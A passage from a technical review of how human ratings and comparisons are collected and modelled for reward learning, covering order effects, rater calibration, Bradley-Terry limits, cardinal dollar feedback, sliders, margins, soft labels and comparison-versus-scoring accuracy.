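A score can also shift towards the quality of the previous target. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) uses translations that at least 15 workers scored in the same order. After standardising each worker's scores, Mathur and colleagues found that a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one, so a correction that assumes contrast would make these scores worse. The effect weakened as reliable workers got further into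 a set of 100. In two yes-or-no tasks, however, reliable workers tended to switch away from their previous answer.

Averaging over 15 workers per translation still left a gap of 0.12. All 15 had seen the same translation just before, so their errors were correlated even though they presumably never spoke to each other.

Evidence of slow drift within a batch is weaker. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Tiredness or a gradual change of standard could explain this.

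Chance could also explain some of the drift. Fifteen people judged each batch in the same order, so if more offensive tweets happened to come early, all 15 would show the decline. The standard errors are calculated as if the 44,550 labels were independent, although they concern only 3,000 tweets. Splitting a batch relies on the same assumption, and here it probably makes the drift look more certain than it is.

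### Feedback that depends on the agent's skill

When a person trains an agent live, their standard for judging it may change with the agent's performance. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (strong praise). The experimenters programmed the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in the first two episodes. In the third, it took the same acceptable but indirect route for every participant.

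The responses to the first step of that third episode were:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others punished. If a learner splits this feedback into absolute judgements, it gets contradictory labels for one action, and these labels vary systematically with what each person had seen.

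MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates the advantage function,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. If the agent usually collects 4 points from some state, an action that leads to 6 points earns feedback of +2. Once the agent has learned to collect 8 points, the same action earns −2. A regression on both labels would give the action a value of zero.

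The experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on past behaviour better than it supports this exact formula. A dog that repeats its acceptable behaviour has an advantage of about zero, but it received the most negative feedback. Participants may have been punishing the lack of progress. They also knew they were training the dog, so people who rate finished answers may give feedback differently.

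If the formula holds, judgements of two actions in the same state under the same policy share the term $V^{\pi}(s)$, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), instead makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback, without training a reward model. They used it to train five behaviours on a physical robot, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends it to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft. A person must keep watching the agent, though, because old feedback refers to a policy that the agent no longer follows.

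### Estimating rater and batch effects

If the record keeps the rater's identity, the model can include each rater's strictness:

$$y_{ij} = r_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $b_j$ is the offset of rater $j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a separate error. *Who and What?* (2026) uses such an offset, called a random intercept, to give each annotator of hateful and offensive text a personal baseline. Offsets for batches work the same way and can absorb changes of mood between sessions.

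The joint loss in the example of five ratings comes from this model. If a batch of five averages one star below the reward model's predictions, that loss attributes 5/6 of a star to the rater's strictness and the rest to slips. But the trajectories may have been worse than predicted, and we can't tell this apart from strictness unless raters rate some of the same trajectories or receive them at random. A single offset also can't represent a rater who uses only the ends of the scale.

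Having every rater score a common set separates strictness from quality. The more each person rates overall, the smaller the share of their work the common set takes up. In the translation data, the median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 further segments, so the 100 common ones were under 3% of the work. For English–Japanese, the median was 800, and the common set took up 11%. Metz and colleagues suggest repeating such checks during training, either with targets whose true reward is known or by asking about the same target again. Repeated questions can reveal drift that a single set at the start would miss.

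### Standardising the ratings

A simpler correction is to subtract the mean of a group of ratings from each rating and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result, called a z-score, removes an offset and a difference in spread. This is safest when the group contains all of a rater's work, because a large random selection of items should be about equally good for every rater. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* notes that z-scores preserve the shape of the distribution of a rater's scores, so they can't undo clustering at the tick marks.

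Standardising ratings within each batch, like numbering the ranks, erases real differences between batches. Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 and ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1 both become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Standardising also exaggerates small differences when a batch has little spread. Ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 4 become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so a difference of one star becomes a gap of 2.3 standard deviations.

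Standardising by rater avoids this, but it ignores which targets the rater saw together. *ELQA* (2022), in which raters scored five answers to each question, notes that its z-scores therefore do not directly measure how a rater ranked the answers to a given question.

Riley and colleagues found that rater z-scores helped most when a study had not grouped its translations. For English–Chinese, z-scores could make up for the missing grouping, but the gain was usually modest when translations were grouped. When each rater gives few ratings, the estimates of their mean and spread may be too noisy. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

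### Comparing within the batch and shuffling the order

Turning the ratings in a batch into comparisons removes any constant offset and any other distortion that keeps the rater's scores in the right order. This suits data where raters differ greatly from one another but each is consistent. The conversion discards the size of the differences between ratings, the overall level of the batch and any ties. The resulting pairs also share errors, as pairs from a ranking do.

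Any order effects in ratings carry over to comparisons derived from them. For the 16 workers whose ratings contradicted their own memory, the derived comparison would have been wrong, whereas asking them to compare the items directly would have given the right answer.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order to reduce order effects. The influence of the previous target then varies between workers, so it averages out. Each individual rating is still as noisy as before, which matters if each target gets only one rating. More of the noise may also appear as disagreement between workers. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) shuffled texts separately for each annotator and suggests that the different orders may explain some of the differences in their scores.

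Shuffling is not always possible. Raters need context to judge sentences from a document, and a person who trains an agent live has to see its early attempts first. For recorded trajectories, mixing early and late attempts in each batch would at least prevent a change in the rater's standard from coinciding with the agent's progress.

### Ratings with arbitrary distortions

All these corrections assume something about how raters distort their scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask what information the scores still carry if each rater may use any scale that gives better targets higher numbers. A common view is that only the order of each rater's own scores is then informative.

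Wang and Shah's simplest case has two raters and two targets, with one target randomly assigned to each rater. Each rater scores only one target, so the scores give no within-rater ranking, and a method that uses only rankings has to guess which target is better. Choosing the target with the higher score doesn't always beat guessing. If one rater's scores are always above the other's, this rule always picks the generous rater's target, which is the better one half of the time. They prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of scales. With many raters per target, comparing means or medians doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

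A rule that involves chance does. It chooses the target with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}.$$

Suppose A deserves 3 stars and B deserves 2. One rater reports these values and the other adds two stars:

| Assignment | Rating of A | Rating of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater sees B | 3 | 4 | 25% |
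| Generous rater sees A | 5 | 2 | 87.5% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 56% of the time. It works because the gap is larger when the generosity and the true difference favor the same target, so it can give large gaps more weight than small ones without knowing which rater is generous. Wang and Shah extend the idea to rankings of many targets. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, their method beats every method that uses only the order of each rater's scores.

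This protection greatly reduces accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In the paper's simulation with two raters, the setting that worked best when one rater was biased was right about 55% of the time in that case. When both raters were accurate, the same setting was right only about 62% of the time, whereas choosing the higher score would always have been right. The results show that badly calibrated scores can contain information beyond their order, but only a little. If either rater had scored both trajectories, the order would have been certain, since the theory here assumes that each rater's own scores are always in the right order.

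## Does an ordering say how much better one option is?

A single comparison shows which target is better, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the difference from repeated comparisons, by assuming that people disagree more often when two targets are close in value. Such estimates would be useful if ratings from badly calibrated people carry little information beyond their order.

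### From disagreement to a gap

If a share $p$ of comparisons favours A over B, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share preferring A | 60% | 73% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted gap | 0.41 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | infinite |

The gap between two fitted scores is measured relative to the noise in people's choices. If tired raters make more mistakes, the fitted gaps shrink, although the trajectories have not changed. Disagreement among raters about goals also shrinks the gaps, even if every rater has a strong preference.

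The formula also fails when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In one, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times, so the fitted score gaps are about equal. Choice frequency measures how reliably people notice and agree on a difference, which need not match how much the difference matters.

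The fit can be perfect and still have this problem. Suppose a developer takes every winning answer from a strong language model and every losing answer, independently, from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model then describes the preferences exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An answer that the strong model writes ten times as often scores $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, whether it is slightly useful or saves a life.

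### One label per pair

Most large datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so the observed share is 0% or 100% and the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ResponseRank* explains why training still produces finite and partly meaningful gaps. A neural network gives similar scores to similar answers, so it can pool evidence from many related pairs. If answers with some feature win 73% of their comparisons, the network can learn a gap of about 1 without seeing any pair twice.

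In simulations with known true values, the sizes of the gaps that Bradley-Terry training learned correlated with the true sizes. But this depends on which answers the network treats as similar, and on a link between frequency and value that was built into the simulations.

Without similar pairs to learn from, the sizes of the gaps between scores are arbitrary. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a grid with a good path, a bad path and a third that is slightly worse than the bad one. An expert compares all three pairs. If each path has its own score and a symmetrical penalty keeps the scores finite, the bad path's score ends up exactly halfway between the other two. The expert would give the same three comparisons whether the larger gap was between the good and bad paths or between the bad path and the third.

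### Whitfill and Slocum's theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove a broader limit on what orderings can show. They consider a developer who has preferences over whole language models, each of which assigns probabilities to a finite set of answers for each of a finite set of prompts. The preferences satisfy four standard axioms:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** a model at least as good as a second, which is at least as good as a third, is at least as good as the third.
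- **Continuity:** if one model is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence:** mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

These axioms hold exactly when some reward $r$ exists such that the developer ranks models by

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

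The reward includes the importance of each prompt. The data are any number of correctly labelled comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. By the theorem, no algorithm using only these data can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

A small case shows why. Model 1 avoids a critical medical error, while Model 2 gives slightly better answers to two other prompts. The values for the first developer come from Whitfill and Slocum's example, and the second developer is added here:

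| Prompt | Better model | Gain for developer 1 | Gain for developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Model 1 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Second prompt | Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | Model 1 leads by 99.6 | Model 2 leads by 0.2 |

Both developers prefer Model 2 on two of the three prompts, so they supply identical comparisons. An algorithm given this data must return the same model to both, which will be wrong for one of them, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot fix this.

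The missing zero point again doesn't affect the ranking of models, but multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 500, as in the medical question, can reverse it. The rewards therefore need a common unit across prompts.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts. The order is enough to choose the best of several finished answers to one prompt. There would be no conflict if a feasible model could combine Model 1's medical answer with Model 2's other two, since both developers would prefer that model. Trade-offs arise because a network has limited capacity and the penalty for drifting keeps it close to its starting point.

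Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their explanation, although poor generalisation could also raise the loss on some examples.

The theorem proves that every algorithm fails for some preference and some set of models, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. It also assumes that the labels contain no random errors. If people's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model with the same noise on every prompt, repeated labels would reveal how much better one option is. The practical case against orderings therefore also relies on the argument about the spelling error and the medical error.

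Asking a different ordinal question would avoid the impossibility. A developer who says "I prefer Model 1 overall" gives only an order, but that is enough to choose between the models in the example. The data in the example don't compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for an amount of money. If a rater would pay $w$ to move from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the loss is

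$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2.$$

Such feedback is relative and cardinal, so people can value avoiding the medical error at $100 and correcting the spelling at 20 cents, even if everyone agrees that both are improvements. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the best feasible model can be identified from enough accurate dollar amounts if the value of a dollar is constant.

The answers for the more than 25,000 judgements came from Chatbot Arena and from a collection of dialogues by Anthropic. The raters reported anecdotally that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing an answer. Some raters valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than as prices.

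To test whether the amounts contain more information than an ordering, Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model with DPO and another with CDPO, a version of DPO that uses the squared error above. On held-out pairs, the reward differences implied by CDPO had a 55.92% lower mean squared error against the stated amounts than DPO's. They conclude that the amounts carry a meaningful signal.

This number is less impressive than it looks, because CDPO trains on the same kind of data and minimises the same error. If a model's predictions have the right average and spread but are otherwise unrelated to the amounts, predicting the average amount for every pair instead would halve the squared error without any knowledge of the answers. The correlation between predicted and stated amounts would be a better test.

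Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they are more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution. But the model's logistic assumption applies to errors in repeated judgements of one pair, not to how the true differences vary from pair to pair.

### Results after training

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. Raters compared the answers to each prompt, stated how much better one was, and then chose the better model overall. In 401 trials, CDPO matched their overall choice 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the two methods' results differed, CDPO matched it 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, with ties counted as matches for both.

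This result supports the claim that knowing how much better one option is helps with trade-offs. It also shows that an ordering is often enough, since the methods agreed in 88% of the trials. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human raters. CDPO received the exact differences between the reward model's scores, while DPO received only the signs of those differences. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and the labels had no human noise.

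The third experiment trained on the human amounts:

| Test | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |
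| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7 | 56.4 |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as expected if it prioritizes large improvements. But both methods ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and the table has no error bars. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the drift penalty. CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly with a weaker penalty but only 34% with a stronger one. The Arena-Hard result is the best evidence from outside the training data, since that test measures wins against another model, but both win rates are very low.

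### Can stated amounts be trusted?

The raters stated amounts but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. Even if people tripled every amount, the best model would stay the same, because only relative sizes matter. Exaggerating some amounts more than others would do more harm. For example, a rater may name $100 for any medical answer because it sounds responsible and costs nothing, and the trained model would then give medical prompts too much weight.

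Comparing amounts between raters is harder. A dollar means less to a rich person, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. As with z-scores, this is safe only if the raters saw similar mixtures of pairs. It also assumes they care equally about good answers. Each training pair had only one rater, so the training data can't be used to check this directly. On a small shared set, the raters' "congruence" was about 67%, which probably means they preferred the same answer that often.

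### Sliders

Graded comparisons offer a middle way between a bare choice and a price. Their losses treat the scale in different ways. Write $d$ for the difference in reward between the two targets, in favour of the one the rater prefers:

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Gap that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Slider at position $\psi$ | $(\psi - d/\beta)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ | $\beta\psi$ |
| Margin $m$ | $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ | no upper limit |
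| Soft label $z$ | $-z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$ | $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$ |

In the slider's loss, $\sigma$ is the spread of the rater's errors, while in the other two it is the logistic function.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let a person compare two robot trajectories with a slider from −1 to 1. 0 means no preference, and each end means a strong preference for one trajectory. Their model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a limit $\beta$ at which the person moves the slider all the way.

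Suppose options A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta = 1.5$. A person who makes no errors sets the slider to 0.67 when comparing A with B, and to 1, the end of the slider, when comparing A with either C or D. An answer at the end therefore shows only that the scores differ by at least 1.5. The loss in the table applies to answers between the ends and ignores rounding to the slider's steps.

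The algorithm learns $\beta$ together with the reward because people differ in how quickly they use the slider's full scale. Two people who both answer 0.5 may therefore not care equally about the difference.

In a simulated driving task, Wilde and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the weights scored 0.86 when learned from sliders and 0.77 when learned from choices with an "about equal" option. The simulated people followed the assumed model with a noise of 0.1.

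In two studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot to serve a drink, and the noise setting had to be 0.35. At that level, someone whose true position is 0.3 would put the slider on the wrong side of zero about one time in five. Sliders still gave better predictions of people's answers to new slider questions. But people did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, so the practical benefit is unproven.

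### Margins

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, raters judged whether one answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than another. The researchers subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference in scores inside the Bradley-Terry loss. For the four grades, they tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both sets assume equal steps between the grades.

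If A beats B and the current gap between their scores is 1, the loss is 0.313 with no margin and 2.127 with a margin of 3. Using a larger margin for a strong preference therefore makes training push harder to widen the gap. But the loss keeps falling after the gap passes the margin, so it never penalizes a large gap for a slight preference.

With margins, the gap between two scores also no longer gives the share of raters who prefer the higher-scored option. If 75% of raters prefer A, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.10. If every rater's preference has a margin of 1, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.78. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that it is unclear what assumption about people would justify such a loss. With a constant margin, the formula for a win matches the one in the Rao-Kupper model of ties, but the margin loss has no term for ties.

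Adding a margin improved accuracy only slightly, mainly on pairs of clearly different answers. Average accuracy was 62.9% with the large margin and 63.0% with the small one. Margins, especially large ones, also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which can disturb policy training. Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert notes that most projects reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

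The scaled loss of Wang and colleagues instead uses the grade as a weight from 1 to 3. This changes how much each pair counts in training, but not the reward gap that fits a given choice frequency. At a gap of 3 on a pair with the strongest grade, the scaled loss is 0.15, while the margin loss is still 0.69. Wang and colleagues add that scaling should reduce the effect of labelling errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

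### Soft labels

A soft label splits the credit for a comparison between the two answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives "slightly better" the label $z = 0.75$, so the loss is smallest when the model predicts a 75% chance that the preferred answer wins, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. A tie has the label 0.5, as it did for Christiano and colleagues, and "better" has the label 1.

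Labels are assumed to be right on average, so if 80% of the population prefers an answer, the labels that different raters give it should average 0.8. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. That number measures expected agreement, not how much better the answer is. Everyone would prefer the answer without the spelling error, so it should get the same label as the answer without the medical error.

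Soft labels can still reduce noise. If raters prefer one option 80% of the time, a win-or-loss label has a variance of 0.16. If they can also answer "same", which counts as 0.5, and they answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, as long as their assumption holds, finer labels reduce the scope for overfitting by lowering the variance.

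They tested this with labels simulated from a large reward model. On RewardBench, the accuracy of two small reward models was:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters (%) | Gemma, 2 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| With a tie option | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the benefit came from adding the tie. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, so the experiment does not show whether people can estimate what share of the population would agree with them.

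### Ordering the preferences themselves

Another approach asks which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses such judgements to infer a margin for each pair instead of fixing it by hand. *ResponseRank* ranks whole sets of comparisons by strength and applies the Plackett-Luce model to the differences in score. If a rater prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the scores should satisfy

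$$r_A - r_B > r_C - r_D > 0.$$

This feedback is ordinal, but under reasonable assumptions, enough of these judgements determine the relative sizes of all the differences. They could also settle the case of the two developers if people compared the medical improvement with the other two improvements combined.

A good signal of preference strength is hard to find. *ResponseRank* tested three signals on a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Ranking by the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance ($p = 0.41$). Response times performed poorly, possibly because raters also had to fill in other fields. Agreement among the four raters worked best, with a gain of 3.0 points. But agreement is again a measure of choice frequency, so ranking by it would still place a spelling error that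 everyone notices as high as a dangerous medical error.

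## Are ratings or comparisons more accurate?

Comparisons leave out the size of a difference, but they may still be better than scores if people make fewer mistakes when comparing. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. In one task, workers either estimated distances between pairs of cities or chose which of two pairs was farther apart.

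To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
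| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no right answers, so the figures for those two tasks show how often workers disagreed with each other.

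Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task, but the advantage ranged from two percentage points for taglines, which could be due to chance, to 29 for distances. The comparison versions were also faster, but they presented the questions in pairs and so may have required fewer answers. The times therefore don't show that one comparison is quicker than one score.

### Why sorted scores differ from comparisons

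Scores can be sorted into a ranking, but sorting people's estimates of distances worked worse than asking them to compare the distances. People therefore probably don't compare two distances by estimating each in miles and reporting the larger. If they did, their comparisons would contain no information that the estimates lacked, because the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, states that no calculation on a set of data can add information to it. Sorting the estimates would then work at least as well as asking for comparisons.

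Someone may know that Seattle is farther from Miami than Chicago is from Detroit without having any idea of the mileage. To give scores, a person must also turn impressions into numbers, and the number may be too high for one item and too low for another. A rater's standard can also change from one score to the next, as it did in Wang and Pananjady's experiments with circles.

Carelessness may explain part of the gap for distances. An error rate of 46% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, and typing sixteen estimates for 20 cents is tedious. If the scoring version led more workers to guess, that is a practical reason to ask for comparisons, but it doesn't show that careful people compare more accurately than they score.

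### Why the noise levels decide

A lower error rate doesn't settle the matter, because a score can carry more information than a comparison. The researchers therefore also studied the accuracy of the final estimates. In their model, $d$ items have true qualities $w_1, \dots, w_d$, and people give $n$ answers spread evenly over the items or pairs:

$$\text{score: } y = w_i + \varepsilon_c, \qquad \text{comparison: } y = \operatorname{sign}(w_i - w_j + \varepsilon_o).$$

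The errors $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_o$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_o$. The formula for comparisons is Thurstone's 1927 model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible method in the worst case. For large $n$, the squared error per item is

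$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ limits how far any item's quality can be from zero. Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers. Collecting more answers therefore reduces both errors by the same factor, and which format is more accurate depends on the noise in each. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* extends the result to a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

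The theorem's bounds are too loose to show which format is better in most real cases. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, the upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound. The bounds guarantee that comparisons are better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons.

For items of nearly equal quality, one can calculate the large-sample error exactly. If people compare all pairs equally often, comparing is more accurate per answer when

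$$\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_c} < \sqrt{\frac{4d}{\pi(d-1)}},$$

which is 1.19 for ten items and approaches 1.13 for very many. One comparison can thus compete with one score, partly because it concerns two items at once. If people compared by silently scoring both items, the two errors would combine and the ratio would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so asking for the scores would be better. Comparing wins only if it avoids some of the noise in scoring. It also becomes less informative when items are so far apart that nearly everyone agrees.

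Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. If the items form two groups and only one compared pair links them, the researchers' bound on the total squared error grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square.

### Estimates from five workers

Three of the tasks had known answers and suitable data for testing the final estimates. The researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each format, fitted the matching model and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over 100 draws. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the items in the true order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to it.

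| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order every time. They also halved the squared error for distances. For spelling mistakes, the two formats had practically equal squared error even though direct comparisons had fewer errors, apparently because the extra detail in the scores made up for their noise. The formats were matched by number of workers, not by time. At the median times, five people counting spelling mistakes would work more than three times as long as five people comparing paragraphs.

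### Measuring the noise in a pilot

The researchers advise collecting a few answers in each format, on items whose true values are known, before choosing one. The age task shows why error rates alone are not enough. Suppose every pair of people had the same true age gap, equal to 1. The 13% error rate in direct comparisons then implies $\sigma_o \approx 0.89$. The 17% error rate for sorted scores implies $\sigma_c \approx 0.74$, because each of these comparisons contains the errors of two scores. The ratio $\sigma_o/\sigma_c$ is 1.20, almost exactly the break-even point for ten items, so the two formats would be about equally accurate per answer. For distances, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.15, which strongly favours comparisons.

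A pilot for reward learning is harder to run because the true values are rarely known. Agreement between raters can stand in for accuracy, but raters may agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. The theorem also assumes that scoring errors are independent and average to zero, so it doesn't account for raters who are consistently strict or lenient. If the main study will give different targets to different raters, the pilot should too. Otherwise it will overstate how accurate scores will be in the main study.

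### Policies learned from ratings and preferences

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask which format leads to a better policy. In their setting, an agent sees a state, takes one action and receives a reward $r$. A rater reports

$$\tilde r = h(r, \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the average rating $\bar h(r)$ rises with the true reward. The average ratings thus put actions in the right order but may distort the gaps between them. In the main example, $\bar h(r) = r^2$. Two actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and takes more ratings to detect.

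The learning algorithm averages each action's ratings and subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer ratings. With this distortion, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, even if the data cover every action equally. When raters instead compare actions according to the Bradley-Terry model, a similarly cautious algorithm has a shortfall that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. Ji and colleagues also construct a case with patchy data in which the rating algorithm never reaches the best policy, because a few extreme ratings of a rarely seen action can outweigh the penalty.

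This advantage comes from the assumptions, because the raters distort their ratings but not their comparisons. Ji and colleagues therefore add a theorem in which comparisons also follow the distorted rewards, with probability $\sigma(\bar h(r_1) - \bar h(r_2))$. For two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, and rating noise with variance $s^2$, they state that the numbers of answers needed to find the better action satisfy

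$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < 0.25\,s^2.$$

Ratings would then need fewer answers whenever $s$ is at most 2. The constant looks too favourable to ratings. If the average ratings differ by a small amount $\Delta$, the majority of $n$ comparisons picks the better action with probability of about $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\Delta/2)$. Splitting $n$ ratings with normal noise between the actions and comparing the averages does so with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\Delta/(2s))$. Ratings therefore need about $s^2$ times as many answers as comparisons, and the two formats need about the same number at $s = 1$. With either constant, comparisons have no automatic advantage once both formats share the same distortion, and which format needs fewer answers again depends on the noise.

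Ji and colleagues infer that people's preferences probably contain less bias and noise than their ratings, because preference learning has worked well in practice. They may be right, but preference learning could also have succeeded because comparisons are easier to collect. The Mechanical Turk experiments are more direct evidence, since they measured the errors in both formats.

### What simulated raters can show

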